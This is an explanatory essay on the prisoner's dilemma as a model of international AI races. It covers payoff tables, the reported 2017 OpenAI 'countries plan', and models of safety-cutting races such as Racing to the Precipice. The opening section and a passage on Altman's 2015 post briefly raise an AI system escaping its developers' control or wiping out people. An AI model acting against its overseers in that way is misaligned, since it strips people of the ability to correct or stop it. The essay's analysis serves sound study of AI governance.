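# The Prisoner's Dilemma Among Nations as an Obstacle to AI Safety Agreements

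## The prisoner's dilemma and how it applies to states building AI

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither betrayed than if both did. Writers on politics and economics have used it to think about arms races, overgrazed pastures and polluted lakes. It has become the usual explanation, in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), of why governments might fail to agree on safety. Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people. Several heads of these companies have warned of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop. A government that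 takes the warning seriously may still continue development because it expects its rival to do the same.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row to see whether real people would settle into what game theorists now call a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only his own. The colleagues did not settle into one. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners in a talk to psychologists at Stanford.

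His story is roughly that a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells, with enough evidence to convict both of only a minor offence. She offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence. If both stay silent, both serve a short one.

### Why both sides defect

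Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" (with the other prisoner, not the prosecutor) and confessing "defecting". A player who defects alone gets T, the temptation, while the player who cooperates alone gets S, the sucker's payoff. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate and P, the punishment, if both defect. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Here T is 3, R is 2, P is 1 and S is 0, and players prefer higher numbers for themselves. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

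| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row therefore does better by defecting whatever Column does, which means that defecting "dominates" cooperating. Column faces the same numbers and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 2. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the table, and a player who switches to cooperation alone drops to 0.

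The argument requires few assumptions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player has to know only his own payoffs. Neither has to be malicious or mistaken about the other. Talking beforehand does not help much, because a promise to stay silent does not change the payoffs.

A penalty can make cooperation the dominant strategy. A fine of 1.5 on each defector lowers T from 3 to 1.5, below the 2 that a player gets from mutual cooperation, and lowers P from 1 to −0.5, below the sucker's 0. Two firms with a contract can rely on a court to impose such a penalty, but states have no court above them that can compel payment. The analogy with international politics starts from this lack of enforcement. Oye (1985) argued in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states, being sovereign, cannot hand over final control of their own conduct, so they cannot guarantee that they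 will keep their promises, even promises that would leave everyone better off.

### The same four numbers in a different order

A small change in the ranking produces a different game, and a different problem for anyone drafting a treaty.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Equilibrium | What an agreement needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Both defect | Enforcement, so that cheating stops paying |
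| Stag hunt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both cooperate, or both defect | Assurance that the other side is complying |
| Deadlock | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Both defect | No bargain exists that both would want |

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. If all the hunters hold their positions, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats a little and the others go hungry. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and only 2 by defecting, so Row has no incentive to cheat a reliable partner. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Each side therefore wants to match the other's choice, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

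Each player may defect because it doubts that the other will cooperate. Let p be Row's estimate of the probability that Column will cooperate. Row's expected payoff is 3p from cooperating and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from defecting, so cooperating is better only when p is above one half. If the sucker's payoff falls from 0 to a disastrous −10, the threshold rises to eleven twelfths, and Row must be more than 90 per cent sure of Column. The political scientist Jervis (1978) made this point in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* with the example of a starving hunter, who may well chase the rabbit even though he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Some writers call the stag hunt a trust dilemma or an assurance game for this reason.

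In a deadlock, defecting is the dominant strategy, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma, but both sides prefer mutual defection, which gives each a payoff of 2, to mutual cooperation, which gives each only 1. An observer who sees two states arming against each other cannot tell which of the two games they are in. Oye thought scholars were too quick to assume it was a prisoner's dilemma. He advised them to ask first whether the parties had any common interest, and only then why they had failed to act on it. If Washington and Moscow had both preferred an arms race to arms control, no amount of skilled diplomacy would have produced a treaty.

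If mutual defection becomes so harmful that it ranks below even the sucker's payoff, the game becomes chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each waits for the other to swerve. Jervis observed that each side then tries to convince the other that it will never back down. Making mutual defection worse can therefore encourage bluffing as well as caution.

### When the game repeats

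Flood and Dresher's colleagues played a hundred rounds, and states also deal with each other repeatedly, over decades. A player who expects more rounds can respond to the other's earlier moves. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the RAND study, described a simple strategy of cooperating until the other side defects, then defecting forever. The threat of permanent defection works only if the players care enough about later rounds.

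Call that weight w, a number between 0 and 1, so that a payoff one round from now counts for w times its face value, a payoff two rounds from now for w², and so on. If both sides cooperate for ever, each receives R + wR + w²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − w). A player who defects today receives T once and then P in every later round, a total of T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperation holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second:

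R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives R ≥ T − w(T − P), and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a player gains by cheating once. The bottom is the difference between the payoff from exploiting the other side and the payoff from mutual defection. With the numbers used here, the threshold for w is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half. At w = 0.9, lasting cooperation is worth 20 and defection only 12. At w = 0.25, cooperation is worth about 2.7 and defection about 3.3, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter cheating. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every value of w. Nobody gains by cooperating alone with a side that always defects.

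The weight w depends on how patient the players are and how likely another round is. The speed of detection also matters. If a cheat goes unnoticed for k rounds and collects T in each, the condition becomes wᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With our numbers and four rounds of undetected cheating, w has to be at least 0.84.

Robert Axelrod, another political scientist, made the case for reciprocity in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). His work is associated with tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other side's previous move. It punishes defection immediately but, unlike Nash's version, resumes cooperation once the defector does. Oye took up the idea and listed what it requires of governments. They must agree on what counts as defection, which the United States and the Soviet Union never quite did during détente. They must be able to detect defection. They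 must also be able to respond in kind, which is hard when domestic arms makers resist every weapon cancellation.

Cooperation breaks down if both players know which round is the last. In round 100 of a hundred-round game, they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Both can foresee this in round 99, so they know that cooperating then will not be rewarded in round 100, and they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to round 1. Oye did not think this was a serious problem for states, because governments seldom know when they will deal with each other for the last time.

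But his argument requires the payoffs to stay roughly the same from one round to the next. A successful surprise attack changes the payoffs in later rounds, so a state contemplating one is in something close to a single-round game. AI may be similar, because if the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others for good, the round in which it succeeded would be the last. Nobody would know in advance when that round would come, so the argument from round 100 would not apply directly. But w includes the chance of a further round, and in our example even perfectly patient players stop cooperating once they put that chance below one half.

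### From prisoners to states building AI

In the AI version, the players are usually states, most often the United States and China, although private companies do most of the development. The two-country model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), covered in its own section below, assumes that governments guide what their firms do. This is a simplification, and the paper acknowledges that states, firms and researchers are running several races at once. Two developers in the same country can also be in a prisoner's dilemma with each other, but their government can bind both by law, a remedy that states lack.

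Racing means developing AI as fast as possible at some cost to safety. Restraint means slowing, limiting or pausing development for the sake of safety, but not necessarily stopping it. T is the payoff to a state that races while the other holds back. It comes mainly from first-mover advantage, which is what a state gains by building a given system before its rival does. The advantages Abraham and colleagues mention are influence over technical standards, new markets, strategic leverage and military strength. S is the payoff to a state that holds back while its rival builds the system first. R is the payoff when both hold back and make slower, safer progress. P is the payoff when both race and cut corners, and neither has a secure lead.

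The game can change depending on who suffers if something goes wrong. Suppose the payoffs start at T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and racing carries an expected harm of 1.5. If the harm falls only on the state that races, T drops to 1.5 and P to −0.5, while S stays at 0. Restraint is then better whatever the rival does, so the states don't need a treaty. If any state's racing exposes everyone to the same disaster, S also drops, to −1.5. The ranking becomes R, T, P, S, which is a stag hunt. Each state prefers to hold back if its rival does, but to race if its rival races, since it would suffer the disaster either way. A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, uses similar reasoning, and which game fits is still disputed.

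Even states that want nothing from each other can end up racing, because much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Jervis called this the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended. Germany's own fleet then alarmed Britain. Jervis argued that the dilemma is mildest when defence has the advantage over attack and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI seems to make the second condition hard to meet. A system that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into someone else's network, and a rival abroad sees only that the system exists.

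Governments may also overlook the possibility of mutual restraint. Jervis reproduced a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The writer compared three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. He thought that if both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but he preferred that to letting Russia build alone, so he recommended the railway. He never considered the fourth possibility, that neither would build.

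For AI, a safety agreement would sit in that missing cell. It might cap the computing power used to train a single system, forbid work on systems above some level of ability, or require agreed tests before a developer releases a model or uses it to help build the next one. Outsiders could check some of these terms much more easily than others, because a large data centre is harder to hide than a change of research priorities inside a company. Most proposals, many of them modelled on Cold War arms control, therefore emphasise verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps its word. Jervis thought inspection could do much to help states that were each willing to cooperate if the other would. He also favoured breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that a single betrayal does little harm and both sides learn from each step. But he cautioned that even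 a perfect inspector can report only what a state is doing now and cannot guarantee what its next government will want.

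## OpenAI's 2017 "countries plan": making it dangerous for a state not to pay

In Tucker's story, a prosecutor chooses which deals to offer the two prisoners and gets confessions from both, though they would both have been better off silent. Most accounts of an AI race have no prosecutor, because the payoffs come from the technology and from what each state fears the other will do with it. But a developer that needed money could try to set the payoffs itself. According to reporting from 2026, senior people at OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT, discussed doing this in 2017. OpenAI says that nobody took the idea seriously.

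### What the reporters described

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the plan in an April 2026 New Yorker article about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, wanted to prevent an arms race. He suggested to executives that AI laboratories might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, a co-founder who is now OpenAI's president, did not see how this would help the company beat its competitors. According to the article, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against*, Brockman instead proposed that OpenAI could make money from the rivalry between world powers, including China and Russia, possibly by getting them to bid against each other.

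Landymore reports in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan to Pit World* that Hedley thought the idea was that this had worked for nuclear weapons. The precedent is strange, because governments built their bombs in their own programmes rather than buying them from a company at auction. Hedley was aghast that his colleagues were asking, in effect, "what if we sold it to Putin?" about what might be the most destructive technology ever invented.

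People inside the company called this the "countries plan". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, told the reporters that Brockman wanted to set up "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding", which would make it "kind of dangerous" to refuse. According to a passage reproduced in *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor, but later that month several employees talked about quitting, and OpenAI abandoned the plan. Hedley thought Altman always gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers.

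OpenAI called this characterisation "ridiculous". It said that nobody took any such plan seriously, and that at most people "batted around" general ideas for frameworks that might encourage nations to cooperate. Brockman also says he was not serious. Farrow and Marantz reply that they reviewed documents from the time and that executives liked the plan. Both sides accept that people at OpenAI talked about how the company might deal with several governments at once, but they disagree about the purpose of the talk and how far it went.

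Clark has an interest in the answer, because he now heads policy at Anthropic, a direct competitor that he founded with Dario Amodei (the researcher who had hired Hedley) and other former OpenAI staff. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, traces the tension between the two companies' founders back to a San Francisco group house in 2016. Clark's position is a reason to be especially careful with the phrase "prisoner's dilemma", which is his and which no account attributes to Brockman. But Clark is not the only source for the story. *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* (Al-Sibai, 2024) reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, had heard "from multiple people" of a plan for the American, Chinese and Russian governments to bid against each other. This is hearsay from a man with a grievance, but he said it almost two years before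 the New Yorker article, which makes it harder to dismiss the story as a competitor's invention in 2026.

The Atlantic published another version in September 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) describes a plan involving the United States, China and Russia for access to OpenAI's future AGI. 聯合新聞網's *AI技術險賣給中俄！OpenAI黑歷史曝光 阿莫戴出走催生Anthropic*, a Chinese-language summary from Taiwan, gives more detail. Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, first imagined an international coalition that would share the benefits of AGI and manage its risks. This became a scheme in which the three governments would bid for rights to the technology. Amodei objected that it could intensify an arms race, encourage human-rights abuses and strip OpenAI of its moral legitimacy.

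That beginning makes OpenAI's denial easier to understand. If the discussion started with a coalition and moved on to an auction, people who remember different parts of it could honestly describe it differently. The two accounts of how the plan ended are harder to reconcile, though neither describes an actual offer to a government. According to the Atlantic, the plan lapsed because Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI. According to the New Yorker, it collapsed within weeks because staff were ready to leave. Microsoft first invested in 2019, so at least one account is probably incomplete.

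Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed the plan and Altman's dealings in the Gulf as national-security concerns in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare. The plan was a concern partly because China or Russia might have ended up with the technology, and partly because of how the offer alone would have affected the governments that received it.

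### Why both states would pay

Clark's label can be checked with a small model, although nobody at OpenAI is known to have written one down and the numbers here are invented. Two states each choose whether to fund the developer (racing) or refuse (restraint). Funding costs f = 2. If only one state funds, it gains an advantage worth g = 6 and the other suffers a loss of h = 5. If at least one state funds, the project goes ahead and exposes both to a risk with an expected harm of r = 1. If both fund, both get the technology, so neither has an advantage and g and h drop out.

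| | Rival refuses | Rival funds |
|---|---|---|
| **State refuses** | R = 0 | S = −h − r = −6 |
| **State funds** | T = g − f − r = 3 | P = −f − r = −3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its rival does, a state is 3 better off funding than refusing, so both pay, and each ends up 3 worse off than if neither had paid. The developer collects 4. Clark's remark about danger refers to the top-right cell, where a state has refused to pay and its rival has the technology.

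The developer can charge more than 2. If its rival refuses, a state does better by funding as long as g − f − r is above 0, so the price must be below g − r. If its rival funds, the state does better by funding as long as −f − r is above −h − r, so the price must be below h. The highest price that keeps both states in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore just under the lesser of g − r and h, which are both 5 in this example. At a price of 4.99, T is 0.01 and P is −5.99. The developer collects 9.98, and each state is almost 6 worse off than if both had refused.

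The higher the price, the easier it is for the states to resist the seller together, if they can talk to each other and agree on a penalty for funding. At a price of 4.99, a state gains only 0.01 by funding instead of refusing, whatever its rival does, so a penalty just above 0.01 would make both refuse. At a price of 2, the gain is 3, so the penalty would have to be more than 3.

The result also depends on how dangerous the states think the project is. If r is 5 instead of 1 and the price is back at 2, T becomes −1, R stays at 0, P becomes −7 and S becomes −10. The ranking is now R, T, P, S, which makes the game a stag hunt. A state no longer gains by being the only one to fund the project, because the advantage is smaller than the price and the danger combined.

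With these payoffs, a state does better by refusing only if it thinks the chance that its rival will refuse is above three quarters. If the shared risk is 6 or more, a state that knew its rival would refuse would not want the technology even for free.

This would have been awkward for OpenAI, whose founders had warned from the start that advanced AI could be catastrophic. thezvi's extracts include a 2015 blog post in which Altman described a machine that wipes people out in pursuit of some other goal. A government that believed this would assign a high value to r and might hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. The plan would have worked best on governments that believed OpenAI's claims about the power of AGI but discounted its warnings.

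### Charging a state that gets nothing

A bidding war suggests an exclusive sale, in which only one state gets the technology. Two decades earlier, the economists Philippe Jehiel, Benny Moldovanu and Ennio Stacchetti had worked out the theory of such sales in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (1996). They considered a seller with a single indivisible object and several possible buyers, each of whom suffers if a rival acquires it.

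In an ordinary auction, a buyer who stays out loses nothing, but here he is harmed by an amount that depends on who wins. The seller can threaten each buyer that if he refuses to take part, the object will go to the rival he most fears. A buyer will pay to prevent that even if he never gets the object, so the seller can collect money from the losers as well as the winner. If the harm to those left out is large enough compared with the value of owning the object, the seller earns most by selling it to nobody and charging everyone for keeping it off the market.

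In the funding game, before any payment, a state that alone has the technology gets g − r, or 5, and a state whose rival alone has it gets −h − r, or −6. The difference is 11, so in an auction each state will bid up to 11. The winner pays 11 and ends up at −6, the same as the loser, who pays nothing.

Now suppose the developer offers to lock the technology away if both states pay, and threatens to give it to the rival of any state that refuses. A state that pays gets 0 minus its payment, and a state that refuses gets −6, so each will pay up to 6.

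| What the developer does | Most it can collect | Each state ends at about |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies both states | 5 from each, 10 in all | −6 |
| Sells to the highest bidder | 11 from the winner | −6 |
| Locks the technology away | 6 from each, 12 in all | −6 |

In every row, the states end up as badly off as if they had refused to pay and their rival had acquired the technology, because the developer charges them as much as they would pay to avoid that outcome. Locking the technology away brings in the most because the harm to an excluded state, 6, is greater than the value of sole ownership, 5. If h were 3 instead of 5, the exclusive sale would bring in 9 and locking the technology away only 8.

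The last row resembles a protection racket. It is the only row with no risk of an accident, so the two states would be paying 12 for restraint they could have had for nothing by agreeing to refuse. OpenAI could hardly have used this version, because by every account it wanted the money to build AGI.

### A threat the seller must be able to carry out

All these sums assume that the states believe the developer. In the model, the threat to sell to a rival is fairly easy to believe, because the rival would pay up to 5 to be the sole owner and the developer would accept. The promise not to sell to anyone else after an exclusive sale is much harder to believe, because the developer can copy software and sell it again, which it could not do with a bomb. A state that had paid 11 to be the only owner would have to trust a company that had just shown it was willing to deal with that state's enemies.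 If the state expected a second sale, it would bid less in the first.

OpenAI also had no AGI to deliver in 2017, so governments would have been buying a claim on something that might never exist. In the Atlantic's version, as reported by 聯合新聞網, Brockman and Sutskever thought that foreign leaders such as Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin might one day force OpenAI to hand over its technology, so the company might as well profit first, while it needed the money. That rationale makes the plan even harder to sell, because a government that expects to be able to take the technology later has less reason to pay for it now.

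A developer's own government can stop the scheme altogether. If the US government can forbid OpenAI, an American company, to sell to China or Russia, and neither has another source, the United States can refuse to pay without penalty, with a payoff of 0 rather than −6. It might still choose to pay up to 5 for sole use of the technology. China and Russia have nothing to bid for. The American government has used a power of this kind. In June 2026 it placed export restrictions on Anthropic over possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and the company temporarily closed access to the model, according to Inc. Russia. The countries plan would therefore have needed a government that could not stop the sale or did not notice it in time.

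By the New Yorker's account, though, employees ended the plan before any government had to act. They had unusual leverage. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and some of its programmers had taken large pay cuts to work there because they thought its purpose was good. An auction among great powers would have undermined its main attraction as an employer. Employees have less of this leverage when a company needs the objectors less, and none if it can replace them.

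### Telling a government that its rival has already started

A developer can also put pressure on a state to pay without offering anything to a rival. Farrow and Marantz reported that Altman met American intelligence officials in the summer of 2017 and warned them of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project". To keep pace with it, he said, his company would need billions from the government. When the officials pressed him for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He made the claim at several meetings, and after one of them he promised to follow up with evidence but never did. Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way.

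Landymore reports that one official who looked into the matter concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Landymore takes this to mean that Altman had made it all up, but the quotation doesn't establish that, because Altman could have repeated a useful rumour without inventing it. thezvi thinks the claim was false at the time, however Altman worded it.

In the funding game, such a claim moves the listener from the left-hand column of the table to the right-hand one, where the rival has already decided to build. This hardly matters when the shared risk is small, because a state will pay up to 5 in either column, but it matters a great deal when the risk is large. With r at 5, a government that is sure no rival is working on AGI will pay at most g − r, which is 1. If it is sure a rival is already working on AGI, it will pay up to h, which is 5, because it expects to face the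 danger anyway. A government worried about safety can therefore decide to race because of a report about its rival, even if its view of the risk hasn't changed.

If the United States had responded with a crash programme, China would have had a good reason to start one, and the claim might have become true. This is Jervis's security dilemma, with the addition of a seller who stood to gain from the alarm. Verification is usually justified as a way to catch cheats, but it could also protect a government from false alarms. In 2017 an intelligence official had to provide that protection by looking into the claim after it was made.

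Developers also face a version of the pressure that the countries plan would have put on governments. A company that turns down money or slows its work may expect a less careful competitor to get ahead. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who says Amodei believes that powerful AI might destroy humanity, but also that survival depends on his company building superintelligence before "less responsible" rivals such as OpenAI and the Chinese government. Altman has told his staff that, for now, OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors, according to Inc. Russia. Each may be right about the other, but the belief is also convenient for a company raising money, and investors have no easy way to tell whether a developer is describing the race or helping to create it.

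## "Racing to the Precipice": how rivals cut safety by degrees

A company that fears a less careful competitor can usually cut safety a little, for example by dropping a week of testing or releasing a model with one known fault, rather than choose between racing and stopping. The two-by-two tables used so far cannot represent these small cuts, and neither can the two-choice model of Abraham and colleagues. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models competitors who each choose how much safety to give up. *AI & Society* published an article version in 2016.

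In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, fixed before the race, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e, or enmity, is how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

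Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. A team can gain at most one point by giving up safety, so skill usually decides the race when μ is large, but cutting safety does when μ is small.

### How far two teams will go

Suppose two equally capable teams have an enmity of 0.8, and a coin toss decides ties. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2, or 0.6. If one team trims its safety to 0.9 while the other stays at 1, the first is certain to win and expects 0.9, while the other expects 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. If both trim, each expects 0.54. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 0.9, R = 0.6, P = 0.54 and S = 0.18. Once both are at 0.9, each has the same reason to go to 0.8. The cuts continue in smaller steps, none of which looks reckless on its own, until both teams have no precautions left and disaster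 is certain.

If one team is ahead, its lead can stop this slide part of the way down. Suppose that each team knows the other's capability, that the leader is ahead by Δ, and that it chooses safety s. If the laggard lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is also what it would then expect to get. Overtaking is not worth it as long as

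(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins, which is s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. The laggard chooses a safety level of (1 − e)Δ/e, which makes the two scores equal. The leader wins ties in this model, but it would lose if it chose any more safety.

If the leader's capability is 0.9, the laggard's is 0.5 and enmity is 0.8, the capability gap Δ is 0.4. The leader's safety level is then 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and the laggard's is 0.1, so both have a score of 0.4. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and the expected payoffs are 0.5 for the leader and 0.1 for the laggard. If both had taken full precautions, these payoffs would have doubled to 1 and 0.2.

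But only the laggard would break an agreement on complete safety. By cutting its safety to just under 0.6, it could win and raise its expected payoff from 0.2 to almost 0.6, whereas the leader already wins in complete safety and has nothing to gain by cheating. The unequal race therefore differs from the standard prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides are tempted to cheat. A penalty of a little over 0.4 on the laggard would hold the agreement together. Lower enmity would also work, since at e = 0.4 the same lead of 0.4 is enough for complete safety.

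### Enmity, numbers and information

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. In the first, no team knows any capability, even its own. In the others, each team knows only its own capability, or all teams know everyone's. The report gives a formula for the chance of disaster in each situation, and the formulas produce these figures:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
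|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity never raises the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that nations and groups could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. A merger also reduces the number of teams, which usually lowers the risk. But having fewer teams can raise the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

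The last three columns are the most surprising. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether it is ahead or behind, so it doesn't know whether cutting safety would change the result or only add risk to a race it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose, since it will probably be beaten unless it cuts safety. But a weak team can win only if all its rivals are weak too. With two teams and a large μ, the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μ². When all capabilities are public, a dangerous race requires only that the second team be close behind the first, and the chance of that shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ. At μ = 10 and maximum enmity, the risk is 1.3 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 9.7 per cent if everyone knows everything.

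The abstract of "Racing to the Precipice" overstates this when it says that the danger grows the more teams know about each other. In the third row of the table, the risk is lower when all capabilities are public than when they are private. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that this can happen when enmity and μ are both low. Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but it is also the hardest condition to bring about. They thought AI research was close to that condition in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not which routes would lead to AI. A developer that has since trained several generations of models knows much more about where it stands.

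The comparison between public and private knowledge depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the team with the higher score wins for certain, so when two teams are almost level, a tiny cut in safety can decide the winner. The second is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so it can use what it knows about a rival to judge how far to cut, but not to reward restraint or punish cheating. The report mentions that secrecy could make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need, but the model doesn't include agreements.

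### If luck can decide the race

Research is not as predictable as this. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but gave the weaker side a chance of winning. Two states have scores k₁ and k₂, again capability minus safety, and the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m is the race's "decisiveness". If the first state is ahead by 0.1, it wins about 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 10 and 99 per cent when m is 50. As m approaches infinity, luck disappears and the model reduces to that of Armstrong and colleagues.

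Suppose two evenly matched states have both chosen safety s, and one considers a further small cut of size ε. Near a tie, the cut raises its chance of winning by εm/4. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the expected gain is εmes/4. The expected loss is ε/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway and the cut makes those wins less safe. The gain and loss are equal when s = 2/(me). With enmity e = 0.8, safety is 0.25 at m = 10 and 0.5 at m = 5, and both states take full precautions at m = 2.5 or below. In the original model, the same two states were certain to cause a disaster.

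Luck also changes how information affects safety. In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when m was above 6 and safer below that. When luck matters, close rivals gain less by cutting corners, but a state that can see it is far behind still has little reason to keep racing. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as private knowledge at every value of m.

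Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what was required, and American scientists worked faster and in secret. If AI follows this pattern, openness about capabilities will do the most good early in development and could become dangerous near the end.

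The paper's historical examples make a weaker case for openness. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the build-up on the lack of reliable information. But they also report that the United States had more than a thousand by 1965, four years after it learned the truth, so its mistake about Soviet strength can't have been the only reason it kept building.

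The model can also include the danger from the loser's carelessness, since a state that is losing the race still runs tests that can go wrong. Consider the case where both states contribute equally to the danger, neither knows its own capability, and enmity is at its maximum. Each state then chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's safety counted, because part of the benefit of its caution goes to a rival whose success it regards as no better than a disaster.

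### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found conditions in which research that makes AI safer backfires, though it would seem an obvious remedy if rivals cut safety because precautions slow them down. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, their preliminary working paper, models two states that learn about a technology over time, through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or (from the second level up) deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level can win without any risk, so states have a reason to wait.

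One example in the paper has an enmity of 0.3 and starts with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1. If the most powerful version available to each has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both deploy it at once. Above about 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which both wait, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Calculated from the paper's settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4 per cent when the risk per deployment is 21 per cent. If safety research lowers that risk to 16 per cent, the chance of disaster over the whole race rises to about 17 per cent.

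Economists call this risk compensation, in which people take more chances when each one becomes less dangerous. Safety research still helps when the states would deploy the technology regardless, which is more likely when enmity is high. But if fear is holding the states back, partly solving a safety problem can be worse than leaving it unsolved. The figures also depend on the states settling into the safest available equilibrium. Stafford and colleagues chose to study that one, and they note that real rivals may not reach it.

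Their other main result is that a gap between rivals can be worse than a tie, provided that enmity is high and even the laggard's crude version has a fair chance of winning. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a tie is the worst case. In the paper's example, a state that deploys the best version it can build runs an 11 per cent risk of disaster, but a state that deploys a version one level below its limit runs only a 1 per cent risk. A laggard at level 1 has no safer version to deploy, so it accepts the 11 per cent risk. If it catches up, it can deploy a version just as capable as its old one at a 1 per cent risk, and it often does.

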